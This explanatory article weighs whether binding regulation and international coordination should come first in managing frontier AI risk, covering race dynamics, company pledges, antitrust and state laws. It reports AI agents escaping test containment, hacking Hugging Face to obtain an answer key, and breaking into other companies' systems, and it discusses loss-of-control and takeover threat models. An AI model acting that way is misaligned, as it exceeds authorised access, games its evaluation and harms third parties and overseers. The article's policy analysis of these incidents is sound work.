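# Whether regulation and international coordination should come first in managing advanced AI risk

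## What does it mean to put regulation and international coordination first?

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to respond to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the disagreement is about what should come first. Some hold that binding national rules and agreements between countries should come before more AI safety research, companies' voluntary precautions, preparing society to absorb accidents, and staying ahead of rival countries. This view is more than twenty years old, and it gained weight in 2026, when leading developers asked governments for ways to slow AI development. Whether it is right depends partly on what "first" means, and people in this debate use the word in at least four senses.

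### Frontier AI and compute

The debate is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions, whereas older programs did one. Developers build such a model by running very large amounts of data through a network of connections. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights or parameters, when the model makes mistakes. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build it.

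A law needs a more precise definition of frontier AI, and proposed definitions differ. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) counts a model as frontier AI only if it is capable enough to endanger public safety. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, also goes by capability, but it includes the agents that developers build on a model (systems that plan and carry out long tasks using other software) and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. A definition based on capability can keep up with the technology, but a regulator can't tell whether a rule applies to a model until someone has tested it.

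A line based on computing power, or compute, is easier to check. Engineers count compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Running a finished model costs far less, so many firms and states can use what only a few could have built. Regulators who want to deal with a handful of companies therefore look at training. The low cost of running models is also why regulators worry about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and nobody can recall after release. But training compute is becoming a less clear dividing line. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly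 come from work done after the initial training and from using more compute each time a model answers.

The testing organisation METR measures what AI agents can do by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes human experts. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the best models had become too capable for the test. The leading companies are aiming for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. (Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" much more broadly, for AI of every sort.) The route to superintelligence that causes most concern is automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Once people are no longer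 needed, this is called recursive self-improvement.

### Four kinds of risk

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts the catastrophic risks into misuse, loss of control, war, and lock-in of harmful conditions such as a stable worldwide dictatorship. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an eventual halt to frontier AI development, but people who reject a halt use much the same list.

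Misuse means using AI to do harm, whether through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. The evidence is firmest for this risk. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

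Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Takeover risk is the extreme case, the chance that systems acting against human wishes take control from people permanently. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for this. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, described a later case in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. An OpenAI model under test used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answer key. This is a long way from takeover, but the model did escape its developer's containment.

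Conflict between states is a risk because AI might shift the balance of power so quickly that a country attacks or sabotages a rival rather than fall behind. Another risk is concentration of power, where one to three companies, or one government, end up controlling AI systems that do most of the world's work. Kokotajlo adds that a government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to care about them.

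People rank these dangers differently, partly because some look at what could eventually happen and others at harm that is already visible. Kokotajlo, who looks at what could eventually happen, ranks loss of control first, concentration of power second and misuse last, except for biological weapons. The World Internet Conference, which looks at visible harm, names misuse and crime among the most pressing concerns, along with false information and failures in critical systems. It also says that people do not yet understand well what would trigger a catastrophe.

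### Regulation and coordination

Regulation means rules that one state makes and enforces, such as a requirement to test a model before release, with a fine for skipping the test. It excludes voluntary commitments, which are public promises by companies that no law enforces. International coordination is a much broader term that covers anything from a hotline between two governments to a treaty with verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying.

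"International coordination" can mean very different policies, which causes confusion. The World Internet Conference uses "coordinated governance" to mean cooperation on testing, verification, incident response and building up countries' capacity, without limiting how capable AI may become. Kokotajlo's proposal, "Plan A", is a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway automated research, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. This is a form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without necessarily stopping them. A government could sign up to the conference's programme while opposing Plan A.

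A state can also regulate without coordinating with others. Export controls, which legally limit the sale of advanced chips, chip-making equipment or models abroad, are a form of regulation, but a state can use them to hold a rival back. In other cases, regulation and coordination need each other. Trager and colleagues argue that domestic regulation "is not sufficient", since people anywhere can access a model online and a pathogen designed in one country can be released in another. The international organisation they propose would certify countries but leave enforcement to its members, whose own laws would bar imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries. Such a treaty would have no effect without national regulators to carry it out.

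### Four meanings of "first"

"First" most plainly means first in time. UN News (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait". Part of the case for starting early is that treaties take time to negotiate. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short survey of the early debate, cites a 2012 argument by Goertzel and Pitt that the public might demand rules only after some startling advance, and that negotiating a treaty would then take considerably longer than the remaining steps to human-level AI. Barnett and Scher argue similarly that governments should build the ability to halt AI development, which they call an "off switch", before anyone has agreed to use it. Those who want research before regulation answer that early rules may be bad and hard to undo. The order of regulation and international coordination also matters. Kokotajlo now thinks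 the United States should regulate at home and then invite China to match it.

"First priority" can also mean the largest share of money and talent. In that sense, even an ambitious agreement might never come first. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial verification hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, while Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions in data centre investment.

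A more demanding claim is that rules are a precondition, without which the other measures fail. Carvão (2024) makes a moderate version of this claim, that regulation is required to create incentives for research into containing catastrophic risks. Barnett and Scher go much further and argue that every path they examine, except an off switch leading to a halt, carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. A single believable path on which safety research succeeds without new rules is enough to refute claims of this type. A precondition also need not be sufficient, and Barnett and Scher themselves list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt.

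Finally, regulation might be the best use of additional effort, such as one more month of work or one more million dollars, given what everyone else is already doing. This depends on how much the extra effort raises the chance of success, as well as on how much success would reduce the risk. Suppose an international agreement would cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and another team of advocates would raise the chance of getting that agreement by a tenth of a point. The team's expected contribution is 0.001 × 20, or 0.02 percentage points. A research project that could be relied on to remove 0.05 points would be a better use of the effort, although the agreement itself would reduce the risk far more. The best use also depends on who is doing the work. Kokotajlo advises hardware engineers to build verification devices and policy specialists to work on limits to research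 compute.

A hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI emergencies could come first in some senses but not others. It could reasonably come first in time, because it is simple and officials would want it before a crisis. But it would never take the largest share of anyone's budget, and it is not a precondition for safety research. Setting it up might be the best use of the next month for the diplomats concerned, but once the line works, another month of work on it would achieve almost nothing.

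The World Internet Conference's advice on priorities similarly calls for the earliest action, relative to the harm, on catastrophic risks, although they are not on its list of the most pressing present concerns. It recommends prompt containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends having testing, capability thresholds and a means of shutdown in place before a system is deployed.

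### The rivals for first place

Five other responses have supporters who would put them ahead of regulation and coordination:

- Technical safety research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when they do not.
- Company self-governance leaves precautions to the developers; 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count.
- Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harmful uses or failures of AI, some of which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats as inevitable even with safeguards.
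- Keeping a national lead appeals to those who, like the contributor to Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, think malevolent AI more likely to come from less free societies.
- Deterrence relies on countries threatening to sabotage any rival project that gets dangerously far ahead.

Most of the alternatives compete with regulation for money and attention more than they contradict it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an analysis of the race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level ability in every area), suggests that deterrence could buy time while cooperation makes better use of it, though cooperation is the only one it endorses with confidence. Keeping a national lead is harder to reconcile with regulation, because a country cannot both slow down and develop AI as fast as possible. Whether slowing down would lose it the lead is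 a separate dispute.

Barnett and Scher rated four possible futures against their four risks. The "light-touch" future is roughly today's arrangement of private development with little government intervention. Some people would add heavy investment in defensive technology. Technical research is not one of the four futures, presumably because it would continue in all of them.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
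|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are two advocates' judgements rather than measurements. Even if taken at face value, they don't favour the halt on every risk. It is the only future rated low for loss of control or war, but it does no better than light-touch or sabotage on lock-in. The ratings also describe each future as if it had already come about. The difficulty of reaching a halt appears in a separate list of drawbacks, so the table can't be used to decide where to direct more effort.

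### An early case for regulation, and one against

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was arguing for regulation well before frontier AI existed. In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, challenged supporters of regulation on a mailing list to "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) responded with a proposal that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations per second, must have human happiness as its only initial motive. In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines, and powerful chips would stop working in large clusters that lacked an inspection certificate. Treaties would set up an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. For Hibbard, regulation came first in the sense that it was a precondition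 for safety. He thought the only chance of a safe outcome was democratic government, pushed by a public movement. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) paired regulation with public research funding, so that regulated projects would outpace illegal ones.

The law professor John McGinnis took the opposite side in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argued that states would not give up a military advantage, that nobody could verify a ban because AI research "can be done in a garage", and that American restraint would therefore strengthen the worst governments. He wanted the United States to fund research into "friendly AI" through peer-reviewed grants instead. He thought this was the best available policy, but he wanted it to start out "modest and inexpensive", so he ranked it first in value without giving it anywhere near the largest share of resources.

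Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear in large facilities, detectable by the resources they consume, rather than in garages. He has been right so far, since frontier training happens in such facilities. McGinnis's point about military advantage doesn't depend on garages, and it still stands. Hibbard's rule itself has held up less well than his means of enforcing it. Inspectors could count chips, but the law would also have required developers to set a machine's goals, and Barnett and Scher complained in 2025 that the field had no robust way to do that.

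## Why might companies and countries be unable to slow down on their own?

People who want binding rules first don't usually claim that AI developers are reckless. Their main argument is about incentives, and it applies to careful developers as much as to careless ones:

1. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including people and countries that had no part in building the system.
2. The rewards for moving faster go mainly to the company or country that moves faster.
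3. A company or country that slows down alone loses ground, and the danger hardly falls, because its rivals carry on.
4. Promises and good intentions leave these incentives as they are. Only common rules, with enforcement behind them, change which choice pays.

If all four premises hold, rules are a precondition for the other responses. A company that spent an extra six months on safety research would give its rivals a six-month lead. Few people dispute the second premise, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the share of the stock market that now depends on AI at roughly 40%. The first premise weakens the fourth, though, because "everyone" includes the developers who are racing. A developer that expects to be harmed by a catastrophe it causes has a selfish reason to be careful, and might slow down without being forced to.

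### A dilemma or a question of trust

A small example from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how much this matters. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to go slowly or race. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

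Suppose two companies or countries, A and B, are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each can race or go slowly. If B goes slowly, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by going slowly. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by going slowly. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Promising to go slowly doesn't help, because each does better by breaking the promise even when the other keeps it. But if a regulator takes 2 points from anyone who races, racing yields 2 or −1, against 3 or 0 for going slowly, so going slowly is always better. This depends on the regulator catching those who race. If it catches only half of them, the expected penalty is 1 point, and racing does as well as going slowly.

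Now suppose that racing alone might well cause a catastrophe that hits the racer too, so that the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2. If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by racing, but if B races, A still does better to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, because each developer wants to go slowly provided it can trust the other to do so. With these payoffs, A should go slowly if it thinks B more likely than not to do the same. Good evidence that B is going slowly is therefore enough to persuade A, without any penalty for racing.

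The lone racer's average payoff depends on how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is worth 0 and racing alone has a 50% chance of causing one, the racer's payoff falls from 4 to an average of 2. Once the chance passes 25%, the average drops below the 3 that each side gets when both go slowly, and the dilemma becomes a game of trust. Just above that threshold, trust has to be very strong. At a 30% chance, A should go slowly only if it is at least 83% sure that B will too.

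Two chief executives who disagree only about the risk can face different incentives. The one who puts it at 10% will race whatever the other does, and the one who puts it at 50%, knowing this, will do better to race as well. Assurances can't fix this, because an honest inspection would only confirm that the optimist is racing. This seems a better argument for enforceable rules than the plain prisoner's dilemma, because it applies even if only one leading developer is an optimist.

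*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers evidence for both a game of trust and a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, as a player in a game of trust would. But it also calls the incentive to cheat quietly "enormous", because a developer that continued while others paused could take the lead, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's stated willingness to pause is weak evidence for a game of trust, since a developer that planned to cheat would say the same thing.

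Even in a true prisoner's dilemma, players who meet repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without an enforcer, because each can threaten to race in every later round if the other cheats. With the payoffs in the table, this threat works as long as each player thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round. Rival companies normally expect many more rounds, but a developer close to recursive self-improvement might not if it thinks the winner of this round will be too far ahead for anyone to punish.

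Slowing down together is harder for countries than for companies, because nobody can reliably fine a great power the way a government can fine companies at home. An agreement between states therefore has to rely more on assurance that the others are complying and on the threat to resume racing. The gains from cheating may also include military power.

### What the number of rivals changes

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the first one built determines the outcome for all of them. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster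 is worth 0 to every team, and winning safely is worth 1. A team's payoff when a rival wins safely depends on the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and at zero enmity it is as good as winning safely oneself.

Suppose teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each team has full enmity, meaning it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the best safety level for each is 1 divided by the number of teams. Two teams then run a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams run an 80% risk. Safety benefits a team only if it wins, so it is worth less to each team as more teams compete. If two teams mind a rival's victory half as much, both choose full safety and the risk falls to zero.

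The race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can then take only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. If it takes more, the runner-up could overtake it by taking less care. With two teams and full enmity, the average lead is one third, so the average risk rises from 50% to 67%.

This finding suggests that openness does not always calm a race, because a lagging developer can use benchmark scores to judge how much safety work it must skip to catch up. But the finding concerns knowledge of capabilities, not inspection of safety practices. The model leaves out such inspection, since its teams choose once, make no agreements and cannot respond to each other. It also assumes that more safety always means slower development, which would not hold for a technique that made an AI system both safer and more useful.

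In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, players act as governments and AI companies and steer AI development over several imagined years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of its facilitators, who had run 43 games over four years. Races destabilized the simulated worlds, and international cooperation was crucial in avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached agreements, but these tended to be fragile.

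This is weak evidence about real governments. The facilitators described patterns they had noticed, without a comparison group, and the designers' rules partly determined how dangerous a race would be. No player loses an election or a company by slowing down, which could make players more cautious than real leaders. The exercises are probably more useful for finding weak points in an agreement before anyone signs it, such as poor cybersecurity, which came up repeatedly.

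### The developers ask for help

On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. Anthropic argued that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that doing so would mostly change which laboratory was ahead. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

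*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement by employees of rival AI developers, described companies and countries as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and a second company. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

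The signatories were a small minority of staff, though they included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi relayed a count from the first evening that used LinkedIn for staff numbers. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was "softpedaling" a serious chance of destroying civilisation.

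One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. This would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because both players already know they would be better off going slowly together, but it could matter a great deal in a game of trust, where each player is looking for signs that the others are willing to go slowly too.

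Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. In January he had thought slowing down essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, as Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls. Two things changed his mind, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And the July incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. Even one or two extra years, if developers spent them on alignment, could in his view greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

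1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

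Anthropic committed to the first step, and Puel calls this the first unilateral commitment of its kind by a laboratory, but a modest one. The evaluators would let Anthropic prove that it was going slowly, which a game of trust requires, but they wouldn't oblige it to go slowly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown that left everyone in their current positions would suit the leader, but that kind of self-interest doesn't explain why OpenAI, which was behind,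 agreed.

### Why the companies can't simply agree among themselves

If the leading companies are in a game of trust, they might be able to agree to slow down by talking to each other. Alaga and Schuett outlined a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause too. All of them would resume only once adequate safeguards were in place. On 4 September 2026, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called for a similar pacing framework, which the laboratories would negotiate and outsiders could verify. The letter presented this as an addition to government action, because the technology might move faster than governments could.

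Antitrust law makes it hard for companies to agree to slow down together. The US Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The classic offence is a cartel whose members agree to produce less, and a pact to improve AI models more slowly looks similar. Good motives are a poor defence. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding by its members because low prices would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Competitors may, however, jointly ask the government to pass a law.

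The problem became concrete on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through their executives' public exchange on 12 September, and that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They trace the coordination back to *Pacing the Frontier*. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI will escape human control if "private self-serving agreements" between companies govern its safety (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

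The plaintiffs must show that a series of public replies to an essay amounts to an agreement, which may be difficult. But such a suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because companies that lose an antitrust case of this kind pay three times the damages. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to start. Huamani reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request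 for an exemption "a ruse" and want to structure safety talks differently.

Altman is right about part of the plan, since each company can let evaluators in and publish the evaluators' findings without an agreement with the others. A joint limit on speed is the part that would slow the race, but it is much riskier legally. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to put government first, at least for binding limits, because the safest legal route to a common speed limit is a law that imposes it.

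### Can competition reward safety?

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also promote safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure pushes its rivals to copy it. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create the same pressure. If this works well enough, the third premise is wrong for many precautions, because a company that takes them gains staff and customers.

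The spread of outside evaluators fits this account. OpenAI promised within hours to match Anthropic, and the White House later recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Safety frameworks are another example. Sixteen companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, which suggests that most acted on their promise.

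Promises that outsiders cannot easily check have fared worse. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On securing model weights against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study scored only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had good security that they did not make public. Even so, the pattern fits what we would expect if competition rewards precautions that recruits and customers can see. Weight security is expensive and invisible to them, and a theft would harm many people besides the company's customers.

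Others can fairly easily see when a company slows down, but slowing down puts it at a much greater disadvantage than publishing a document does. A recruit may admire a company for giving outside evaluators access and still prefer to work on the most capable model. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

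Companies have slowed down on their own, but only briefly. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the July incident, and according to Fortune, it paused again in late September after its agents escaped another secure environment. These pauses are evidence against the claim that a company can never stop on its own, but they don't tell us much about whether one could slow down for a year, when its disadvantage would keep growing and there might be no new accident to justify the slowdown.

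It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its own rules in July. Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in the company's safety policy (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. By late July it had not confirmed whether the incident met the threshold, and because the policy was voluntary, nobody else could decide.

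Amodei does not rely on leading by example alone. In January 2026, he predicted that commercial competition would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own, and wrote that "the only solution is legislation" (Lockwood, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). His November essay set out five principles for such a law.

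## What can national rules require, and what do they require now?

Amodei's call for legislation doesn't specify what a law should require. A law could require developers only to publish their safety plans. It could also keep a dangerous model off the market, or limit how far AI systems may go in designing their successors. As of December 2026, the binding American rules are state laws, mostly of the first and mildest kind. The federal government has relied on promises from the companies.

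| Rule | Status | Main demand on frontier developers | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, but report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding from 1 January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
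| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test the most powerful models and reduce their risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, generative AI measures | Binding since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public | Suspension of the service |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Give the government early access to some models | None |
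| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Promise | Set up internal controls and hire an outside auditor | None |

### Published safety plans

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These companies must publish a framework that explains which capabilities they would consider dangerous, how they test for those capabilities, what they do if a model has them, and how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. The operation count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. It excludes the compute a model uses when it answers, which is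 a growing source of capability.

A published plan reduces risk indirectly, by letting outsiders compare it with what the company does. SB 53 also makes the plan enforceable, since a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This matters for the July incident at OpenAI. If the framework OpenAI published under SB 53 includes its pledge to pause at the "critical" level, the pledge is no longer purely voluntary, and California's attorney general could sue over a breach.

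But SB 53 sets no minimum for how safe a plan must be. A company that promises little and does what it promised has complied. It can even weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties, and a leading developer might earn that back within hours of releasing a model early.

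Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how an amendment cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, is close to California's law, but it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and lets the regulator write further rules. The law firm Davis Polk points out that developers must also file a disclosure statement and help pay for the oversight. The power to write rules may matter more than the fines, because the regulator can add detail without another vote in the legislature.

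### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Accident reports let companies learn from each other's failures, and might let a regulator spot a pattern before a disaster. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours in all three states.

The weakness is the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The only other kind of incident is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a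 materially greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report what happened in July, when its agents broke into two companies' systems. Nobody was hurt, and hacking a third party is not the same as deceiving one's developer. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident would probably depend on whether the agents also deceived it. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The state laws would not require developers to report many of the similar near misses in AI.

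A company may know about a danger and keep quiet, so some laws protect employees who report it. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who happens to notice a danger, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but the RAISE Act does not.

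### Liability

Making developers pay for the harm their models do gives them a financial reason to prevent it, and a regulator doesn't have to work out in advance which precautions are worth taking. The state laws make little use of liability. Only state authorities can enforce the RAISE Act's penalties, and the act expressly gives injured people no new right to sue. They can still bring ordinary negligence claims, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) says that holding companies liable for reckless releases would probably require new legislation.

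Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. Its financial incentive to be careful is therefore at most a hundredth of what it should be. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, although no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. Liability is a reasonable way to deal with fraud or a moderately damaging cyberattack, but it can't do much about the catastrophes that most worry advocates of regulation.

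### Tests and audits

Besides tests of models, rules can require audits of whether companies did what they were supposed to do. Illinois is the first state to require such audits. From 2028, large developers must have an independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety check their compliance every year, and must publish a redacted copy of the report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This makes it harder for a developer to break a promise unnoticed. However, *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as checks of compliance with the companies' own standards, so a developer with a weak plan could pass every year.

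The EU AI Act comes closer to setting a standard of its own. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a "systemic risk". Developers of these models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission can disagree with a developer's judgment that its safeguards are good enough. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million.

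Developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed longer delays for the parts of the act that cover high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, announced expanded testing agreements with developers in May. Companies often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what the models could do if someone bypassed those safeguards. The June executive order added a process, run partly by the National Security Agency (NSA), that uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government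 access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, says that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

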